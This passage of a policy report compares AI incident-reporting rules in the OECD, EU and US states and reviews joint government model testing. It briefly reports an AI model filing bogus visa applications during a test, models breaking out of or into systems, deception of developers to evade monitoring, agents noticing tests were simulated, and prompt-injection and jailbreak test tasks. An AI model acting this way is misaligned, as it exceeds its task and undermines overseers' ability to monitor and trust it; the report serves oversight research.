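The visa applications that Anthropic's model filed on the State Department's public website show why the last row is empty. There was no flaw to enter in the CVE catalogue and no intruder to trace. Even if the site had belonged to an EU government, the event would probably not have counted under NIS2, because an incident must compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. It would stretch that definition to say that 20 bogus applications damage the integrity of a government's records. In some of the 2026 break-ins by models under test, however, the victims could report an ordinary intrusion.

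*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) advises governments to start by collecting reports of AI security incidents. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. He argues that governments already know how to collect security data, and that companies are less resistant to reporting it than to reporting other harms, because records of those harms could help people sue them. He also warns against forcing security methods onto other kinds of AI incident.

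This is a sensible first step, and it would cover stolen weights. But governments might stop there, and they have no other channel for the remaining incidents. Those incidents also call for different information. A response team can tell others to block an address or install an update. But if a model has misread the limits of its task, other governments need to know where else it is running with similar tools and instructions, and usually only the developer and its customers can tell them.

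## The OECD framework and the reporting laws of the EU and US states

Developers often know where else a misbehaving model is running, but governments can count on being told only if a law requires it. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. The OECD has no power over companies, but it has designed a standard reporting format so that authorities in different countries can compare the reports they receive.

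### The OECD's definitions

Under the OECD's 2024 definitions, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Thousands of altered photographs can therefore count as one incident. The harm can be an injury, a power cut, or a breach of labour or intellectual property law. A serious incident involves, for example, a death or the serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A disaster is a serious incident that may overwhelm a community's ability to cope. The OECD also divides hazards into two grades, depending on how bad the harm could be. It sets no numerical thresholds for any of these levels, so one ministry may record as an incident what another would record as a serious incident.

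### Seven mandatory answers out of 29

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, drew on four existing sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its own incident monitor, and the AI Incident Database. Together these contained 88 criteria for describing an incident, a product or an AI system. The framework, which the OECD published in February 2025, keeps ten that appear in at least three of the four sources and adds 19 for details that those ten miss. Only seven of the resulting 29 are mandatory:

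- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it, for example as a direct cause or a contributing factor
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, from hazard to disaster
- the type of harm, such as physical, psychological or economic

The optional criteria include the date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, the company behind it, how much autonomy the system had, whether several AI systems were interacting, and how to reproduce the incident. A foreign government would need most of these details to tell whether the same incident could happen in its country. A report with only the mandatory answers may not identify the model involved.

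Requiring so little information makes sense because anyone can submit a report, including a victim who doesn't know which model a bank or an employer was using. Developers do know, so a government could require more from them than from the public. The framework allows this, since countries can make further criteria mandatory. Countries also decide for themselves how to respond to a report. Perset and colleagues expect the resulting differences to reveal something about how countries perceive incidents. But the differences will also make the data harder to compare, because only the seven core answers will reliably appear in every country's reports.

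The visa applications that Anthropic's model filed during a test show how a near miss would be reported on the form. The reporter could easily classify the severity as "hazard". The type of harm is also mandatory, but the form has no option for "none", so the reporter would have to choose "other" or name a harm that did not happen. The most useful answers, such as the model's autonomy and the steps to reproduce its behaviour, would be optional.

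The OECD framework is a data format. It sets no deadline, names no recipient and gives no guidance on what to do after an incident. Its influence depends on whether lawmakers copy it. The EU may do so, since the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* mentions alignment with the framework as an aim. California's reporting form has to cover much less: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a model the company was using internally. The OECD form has no separate entry for internal use, although companies often run their strongest models internally before releasing them.

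### Incidents that reach the news

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents do not depend on a legal duty to report. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches news sites automatically and classifies the incidents and hazards it finds. It selects outlets by web traffic, which favours large ones. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts cases from the public, including alleged harms and near misses, and editors review each one before adding it. They then classify it under two schemes, one with 70 criteria for the harm and its setting, and the other with 18 for the system's goals, its methods and the causes of its failure.

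These collections are good at showing what kinds of harm the public already knows about. Nine of the ten cases that Gomez and colleagues used to test their criteria for international alerts have entries in the AI Incident Database. One is an espionage campaign in which hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic detected the campaign itself, and if the company hadn't disclosed it, the database would probably have had nothing to record. The database would probably also miss a model that escapes its test environment for an hour, or stolen weights that nobody has used yet, unless the developer disclosed the incident.

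News articles also describe harm better than its causes. A journalist can interview a victim but rarely sees the logs, the model's instructions or the tools it could use. Wei and Heim conclude that independent databases often lack the information people need to learn from an incident, and that these databases lack support from industry and government. Most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. The number of entries is also a poor measure of risk because, like NASA's count of pilot reports, it depends on how attentive people are.

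The OECD has said it will open its monitor to submissions from anyone, using the 29 criteria. According to *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an OECD article on the plan, submissions would come from people with a range of backgrounds, which should bring in more reports from victims and users. But the change gives a company no new reason to report an embarrassing failure that nobody outside the company has noticed.

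### The laws compared

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control machinery. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 55. The American laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's.

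| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and the Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | In practice from December 2027 | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | The same; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | A "critical safety incident" | The same as California |
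| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Recipient | The national authority where the incident happened | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
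| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | The same | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the public records law |

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates, even if it formally applies sooner.

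The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives two aims for the duty to report: an early warning system for the authorities and clear accountability for companies. These aims tend to conflict, as Wei and Heim found in older industries. The early warning is also limited because the reports come after somebody has suffered harm, so they can warn the authorities about a pattern but not about the first case.

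California and New York use almost identical definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in a database of AI policy documents, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.
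- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

Deception by the model is the only kind of incident that is reportable before anyone has been hurt or any property damaged. The thresholds in the definition of catastrophic risk also exclude a wide range of serious harm. If a terrorist used a model's expert help to make a nerve agent and killed 40 people, with no one else seriously hurt, the developer would probably have no duty to report it to either state. Because the definition refers to "a single incident", the deaths from two separate attacks that killed 30 people each would not be counted together.

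Gomez and colleagues contrast these thresholds with the EU's rules for computer failures at banks. A bank has to assess, among other things, whether a failure affects more than 10% of its users or 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, reaches at least two member states, or costs more than €100,000. It also has to group failures that share a root cause. AI developers could count users and hours in the same way, so lawmakers would not have to choose between a vague phrase such as "serious harm" and a billion-dollar threshold.

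New York's governor signed a tougher first version of the state's law in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would narrow it. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The main differences for incident reporting are New York's shorter deadline and the state's power to write detailed rules later. The reporting period starts once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the developer cannot wait until it is certain.

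The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets fines for failing to report of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report but do not face these fines.

New York is still building the office that will receive the reports. The office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

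Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law, which also has a 72-hour deadline. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that these state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means nearly every major developer in the world. A Chinese company could therefore have to report incidents to New York, though the state would have little power to enforce the law against a company with no business or property in the United States.

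Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. If it or a federal agency creates an equivalent reporting rule, all three states can let developers follow that rule instead of the state's, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. New York would still get a copy of each report. The federal government could also try to overturn the state laws, since a presidential order directs agencies to challenge those the government considers too burdensome.

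### A theft with no known victims

Suppose a developer in California discovers on a Monday that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest frontier model. By Friday nobody has seen the copy in use. The developer offers the model in New York and the EU and has signed the Code of Practice.

| Rule | What the developer must do by Friday |
|---|---|
| OECD framework | Nothing, though anyone could record the theft as a hazard or serious hazard |
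| EU, Article 73 | Nothing, because no harm has followed |
| EU, Article 55 without the Code | Probably nothing, for the same reason |
| EU, Code of Practice | Prepare an initial report, due at the AI Office within five days of the discovery |
| California, SB 53 | Nothing, because nobody has died or been injured |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Nothing by law, but a member can warn the other members |

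The Code is the only one of these instruments that clearly requires a report to a government. It treats the copying of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days. The developer must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. But the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. A company that has not signed could argue that the Act's own definition requires harm.

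So a European office has a better claim to hear about a theft in California than the state of California does. (General cybersecurity laws may separately require a notice of the break-in.)

The state laws require a report if the theft later leads to an injury, but the developer may never find out, because a hospital attacked months later may have no way to tell which model the attackers used. Gomez and colleagues therefore want thefts reported before any harm occurs. They quote a slightly broader definition that includes property damage, but it comes from SB 53's provisions on reports by employees, and the narrower definition applies to reports by companies.

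The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 counted the theft of model weights as a safety incident if the theft provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments removed this provision.

Lawmakers may reasonably leave out failed attacks and stolen laptops so that regulators don't receive too many reports of minor intrusions. But that doesn't justify leaving out the confirmed copying of a frontier model's weights, which should be rare and which other governments would urgently want to know about. Large developers must also send both states summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries could mention weak security before a theft, but they would be a slow way to report the theft itself.

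The Frontier Model Forum's agreement does cover the theft, since its members have agreed to share information about threats that include unauthorised access to models. A warning could lead the other members to check for the same intruder within hours, and no regulator is likely to prompt those checks as quickly.

However, the agreement has large gaps in membership. The Chinese developers are outside it, and so was xAI in 2025, when the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that the company systematically shared such information with others. The institute also found no company framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its second safety level, and Google DeepMind aimed to tell authorities about models that posed an unmitigated and material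 risk to public safety. Both commitments concern what a model can do, so neither clearly covers a theft. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies.

### Whether a report can go abroad

None of these laws requires the authority that receives a report to tell a foreign government, and they differ on whether it may.

The EU's law is the clearest. As adopted in 2024, Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. The EU could therefore pass on the stolen-weights report, but only to countries with which it already has such an arrangement, so these are best negotiated before an emergency.

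California's SB 53 lists who may receive a report: the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list includes no foreign governments, and a court would probably read it as complete, so a warning for Britain or Japan would have to go through the federal government. The law does not require California to send reports to the federal government, and it sets no deadline for doing so.

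New York's law is looser, letting its office send reports to "other governmental entities", a term the law does not define. The office may consider the severity of an incident, continuing risks and the need to coordinate with other agencies "or other entities". This wording neither includes nor excludes foreign governments. Even if New York's lawyers decided it includes them, the exemption from New York's public records law would not bind an authority in another country, so a developer could object that its trade secrets were no longer safe. The federal government might also object, since it usually handles relations with foreign governments.

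New York can also pass on the quarterly summaries of internal risk, whereas California's list of recipients applies only to incident reports from companies and reports from employees. This could be the more valuable power for early warning, because the summaries describe risks that have not yet caused harm.

Even the American states have no settled channel for sharing safety reports with each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using a platform that financial regulators already have for exchanging confidential information. A similar approach could work internationally, since financial and cybersecurity authorities have long exchanged secrets, but it would need a legal basis in each country.

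Foreign governments will at least be able to read the states' annual summaries, if the states publish them. California's are due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. The anonymised totals in them may show whether a type of incident is becoming more common, but the summaries will arrive too late to serve as a warning.

### Who else could report

The state laws rely mainly on developers to report incidents. California and New York also let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but officials have to review only the developers' reports and can choose whether to review the rest.

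Older industries usually cast a wider net. Wei and Heim studied American reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the systems on seven dimensions:

- the goal: learning or accountability
- who reports, and to whom
- the type of incident: safety, rights or security
- how far the risk had developed: a hazard, a situation that exposes people to it, a near miss or actual harm
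- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether the reporter's identity is open, confidential or anonymous
- what happens afterwards: sharing, publication, an audit or regulatory action

The California and New York laws are mandatory systems for holding companies accountable, mostly for actual harm. Neither state has a confidential scheme like the one NASA runs for pilots, although California's SB 53 has a separate channel for reports by employees. Eight of the nine industries have official or other reporting systems in addition to independent databases, and some have many. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for groups ranging from flight attendants to airport staff.

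Reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife show why it helps to collect incident reports from several sources. A study by Dolbeer, cited by Wei and Heim, estimated that the FAA receives reports of about 91% of such collisions involving commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that others had already submitted.

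Cloud providers and business customers could play a similar part for AI. A cloud provider might notice an unknown customer running a very large model, and a business might notice an agent using a password it was never given. Neither has to report under the state laws, because companies that only host or use another company's model do not count as frontier developers. Requiring all of them to report would produce many duplicates and false alarms. A voluntary channel, with officials required to read the reports, would be a less burdensome start.

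Wei and Heim's study shows that regulators in dangerous industries rarely depend on a single kind of reporter. AI companies have at least as much reason as airlines to keep quiet about incidents. The study cannot show which design works best, because Wei and Heim chose their examples deliberately and looked only at the United States.

### Harms that never start or stop

All of these laws assume that an incident happens on a particular day. Gomez and colleagues point out that some AI harms are always present at a low level across a huge population, and call them "standing conditions". They cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of a possible mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. They also cite Anthropic's research on 1.5 million Claude conversations. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to disempower the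 user, for example by distorting their judgement, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

Neither figure shows that AI caused the harm, since some of those users would have been ill anyway. That makes a normal reporting rule nearly useless. If half a million troubled users count as an incident, the threshold will be met every week and officials will soon ignore the reports. Counting each conversation separately has the opposite problem, because none may ever be serious enough to report.

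Gomez and colleagues propose "tolerance-based monitoring", an approach borrowed from finance. Banks expect to lose some money to fraud every month, so they compare their losses with a normal level and act when they exceed a set tolerance. For AI, a developer would continuously measure the rate of a particular harm and report any abnormal change in its frequency, severity or distribution. If a regulator set the tolerance for signs of a mental health crisis at 0.08% of weekly users, a developer would have to report a rise from 0.07% to 0.09% after a model update, even if no single conversation looked unusual. With as many users as the OpenAI figures imply, that rise would mean about 140,000 more people a week showing such signs.

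Before anyone can set a sensible tolerance, developers and regulators first need common categories, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures overlap but don't match. They then need continuous measurements instead of occasional research papers. Gomez and colleagues warn that if regulators skip these steps, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline.

The proposal fills a gap, but it has problems that better categories will not solve. Developers detect these harms with their own software, and an update to that software could raise or lower the measured rate even if users stayed the same. Running the old and new versions side by side for a while would help, especially if an outside auditor could check the results. Using a baseline also means treating the existing level of harm as normal. If 500,000 people a week is already too many, a rule triggered only by increases would not catch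 that, so regulators would also need an absolute limit.

International use would also require separate figures for each country. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users live in one country and the rate of apparent crises there doubles, perhaps because the model handles the local language badly. The worldwide rate would rise only from 0.07% to 0.0707%, well within any plausible tolerance, so the country's government would not be alerted.

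## Joint model testing by government institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test models for dangers. Few institutes can test every frontier model in depth, and the developer usually decides who gets access to a model before its release. Most governments therefore depend on what developers and other institutes choose to share.

### Five things institutes can share

| What an institute shares | What the recipient can do with it | Main risk |
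|---|---|---|
| Methods | Design its own test | Very little |
| Test code and questions | Run the same test | Models may learn the questions in training, which spoils the test |
| Summary results | Compare the model with others | Readers may misunderstand a score, and attackers learn which model to use |
| Full transcripts | Check the scoring and see how the model succeeded or failed | They may contain working attacks or jailbreaks |
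| Access to an unreleased model | Run any test it likes | Misuse of the model, or a leak of the developer's secrets |

A transcript is the full record of what a model received, wrote and did during a test. The table is ordered roughly from least to most sensitive, but sensitivity also depends on the subject of the test. Code for testing school arithmetic is harmless, while a set of questions about nerve agents may be more dangerous than a summary of how well a model answered them.

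Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators share information openly by default, with three levels of detail for different audiences (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *What information should AI evaluators share?*). The public should get enough to understand a result but nothing that would help an attacker. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material, including methods for jailbreaking a model, under controls. Developers may need the details of every weakness to fix it.

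The Canadian institute also advises evaluators to keep a large share of their test questions private, so that developers cannot train models on them. But if an institute also hides its questions from other institutes, its results are hard to check.

### The International Network

Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. Its new purpose is to strengthen the science of measuring and evaluating AI.

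The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. The Network's name change made little practical difference, because its joint tests had been about methods from the start. But the Network has never had the features of a warning system. The principles and guidance it published in 2026 don't require members to tell each other about dangerous results, and they set no deadline for doing so.

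China is the most important country missing from the Network, since its developers make the strongest models outside the United States. India is not a member either, Germany belongs only through the EU, and nobody from Latin America or the Middle East takes part. Chinese membership looks unlikely while the United States sees the Network as it does now. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI as seeking technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

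### The 2024 pilot: one model, three scores

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes three public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). GSM8K contains maths problems for schoolchildren. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The American institute also ran MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The institutes wanted to learn how to test together, and they knew that some of these tests were too easy for the model.

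On GSM8K, all three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The Americans measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how each program extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much the model could write before the program cut it off. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which means about three-fifths of the errors in its first run came from the test itself. The teams could hardly have found the mistake if Singapore had shared only its headline score.

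SQuAD2.0 exposed a harder problem, because this time nobody had made a mistake. The institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways:

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed, and tuned for this benchmark | 82.7 |

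The score is an average of F1, which combines precision P (the share of the words in the model's answer that belong there) with recall R (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the correct answer is "Carnegie Mellon University". A model that writes "It was at Carnegie Mellon University" has perfect recall, but only three of its six words belong to the answer, so its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.67. A model that writes only the name scores 1. Telling a model to answer briefly can therefore raise its score without making it better at reading. This may explain part of the American result, but the team changed both the instructions and the reasoning, so the scores alone don't show how much each change contributed.

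The British and American scores differed by 9.4 points, far more than their margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3. If the three governments had agreed to warn one another about any model that scored above 80, the United States would have sent a warning and the other two would not. All three scores would still have been correct, since the British measured how the model performs with simple instructions and the Americans came closer to measuring the best it can do.

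When governments share raw test scores, the recipient also needs at least the exact model version, the prompts, the output limits and the scoring rule. If a result might lead to a warning, the recipient would also want the transcripts or the means to repeat the test. An easier partial solution, which the three institutes also tried, is to report how the score varies with the settings.

### February 2025: ten languages

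Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts per language on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, though some languages were tested on only part of it. Another AI model graded every answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and people who knew the language then checked the grades.

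On average, the human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues name both models but don't reveal which model got which score. Safeguards usually worked slightly better in English than in other languages, although both models did surprisingly worse on privacy in English than in some other languages. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time.

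The automated grader was much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreement occurred when the model began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the sample would need. The grader passed this answer, but the human reviewer failed it.

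An institute with no speakers of a language could send another government a wrong score for that language without being able to detect the error. Even fluent reviewers may disagree because their countries' laws differ. The Canadian team found that some Cantonese prompts meant to test for misuse involved activity that was legal in Canada, including one about the poem *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had expired there.

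In a second part of the exercise, the institutes tested whether Mistral Large was better at hacking in one language than another. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports 800 runs of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, in English and Korean, and 130,000 runs of a French benchmark. This time the institutes agreed on prompts and software before they started, and found that doing so made the results quicker to review. The United States contributed to the analysis.

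### July 2025: agents

The Network's third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not list the United States among the participants. The testers still used American code, because CAISI had put its version of Cybench online.

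Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group was easy to carry out unsafely. In one of these tasks, an agent had to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

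A large proprietary model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average, and a smaller downloadable one in about 23%. The best result in any language was 57%. These figures probably understate how safe the agents were, because refusing a harmless task also counted as a failure, as did being unable to operate a tool in some cases. In English, agents failed to carry out around 30% of the harmless tasks, and translation errors broke some tools in other languages. The figures also come from a single run, in which a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

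Some agents detected that the test situation wasn't real. One made up a false identity for a US Social Security application and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if the application had seemed real, so the test may not predict what it would do in real use. Automated graders also did worse than in the earlier exercise. The institutes used two, which disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.

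The United Kingdom led a separate set of hacking tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The testers gave two downloadable models, E and F, ten attempts at each Cybench challenge and at each of 79 tasks from Intercode, an easier benchmark. They then changed the settings one at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the prompt made no significant difference to the success rate. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), helped very little.

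But the number of attempts and the way of counting them strongly affected the results. Model E solved 49% of the Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others, and for Model F the share was 57%. If one institute counts a task as solved after a single success and another averages all ten attempts, they will report very different abilities from identical transcripts.

The institutes also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In their full report, Seah and colleagues write that Model E did worse at high temperatures while Model F was unaffected. The British summary reverses the two models. The full report is more likely to be right, because it also explains why Model F was unaffected. Other settings limited its randomness. The error did no harm here, but a government with only the summary would have adjusted the wrong model.

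Nearly all the models in the three exercises were publicly downloadable, and no institute appears to have shared an unreleased model. The exercises are good evidence that institutes can exchange code and transcripts and correct one another's mistakes, but weak evidence that a government would do the same with a model it considered dangerous.

### Eight principles and a first guide

In February 2026 the Network published eight areas of consensus, set out in UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

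- Decide what an evaluation is for before designing it.
- Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
- Choose settings that fit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists.
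- Report uncertainty, and test under realistic conditions.
- Take different languages and cultures into account.

The third principle addresses the problem the pilot found with SQuAD2.0, and the last reflects the work on languages. The Network also listed five questions it had not settled: whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, what to test first when money and staff are short, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI system instead of only the model inside it. The question of what to share matters most for cooperation between governments, and Canada's advice on openness is one institute's answer. Singapore has written about testing complete systems and France about priorities, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*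 (2026).

The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It gives sensible advice on comparing scores. Evaluators should judge all outputs with the same criteria and graders. But they may prompt models differently when measuring the best each can do, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. They should tune their prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another. Otherwise the score partly measures how well the prompt fits those particular questions.

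Evaluators should also keep complete logs and record the model's version, its settings and the company that ran it, because the same model can perform differently on different companies' servers. These records would show a foreign government exactly what an institute had tested, information that regulators who relied on American tests of the 737 MAX could not get.

However, the guide covers only automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out agents, resistance to jailbreaks, how a model tends to behave, and how much a model helps a person carry out a task such as building a weapon. It also leaves out how to interpret results. These are the areas where a government would most want to trust a foreign warning. The Network plans to work on agents next.

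### Tests before release

The British and American institutes had already gone further than the Network in late 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The developers gave them access voluntarily. The institutes tested the models' abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and published their findings in November and December, after each model's release.

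Government institutes later gained deeper access to models. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, non-public versions, and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The researchers tried to get around early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. An institute that receives a model only after release can still find problems, but users may already have been exposed to them.

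### Which governments had access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure important software. Governments would want to exchange evaluations of a model like this, and they were treated very unequally.

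| Government or body | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| United States | Access to the model, and briefings from Anthropic |
| United Kingdom | Its institute tested two versions |
| European Union | No access in April or May; reportedly admitted in early June, then cut off |
| Germany | Talks with Anthropic, but no access for testing in April |
| NATO | Reportedly admitted in June |
| Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, South Korea and others | Organisations there reportedly joined in June; no sign that government testers had access |
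| China, Kenya and Singapore | No sign of access |

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American government was one of roughly 200 organisations that had access to the model. Anthropic also briefed senior officials, including some at CAISI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, on how the model could be used for attack and defence, according to Defense One (2026).

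Britain is the only country outside the United States whose government is known to have tested Claude Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. In the institute's simulated company network, an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a month later a newer version finished in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that the first version could not.

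The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the British institute could not say whether the model would beat a well-defended network. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the success rate precisely. By a standard formula, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten with a rate of about 31% to 83%. Part of the apparent improvement could therefore be luck, although completing the second simulation was new.

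Test results also depend on how much computing the model can use. The institute allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit. In the Network's 2025 exercise, weaker models had gained almost nothing beyond 2.5 million tokens. An institute that had kept to that lower figure would probably have badly underestimated Mythos Preview.

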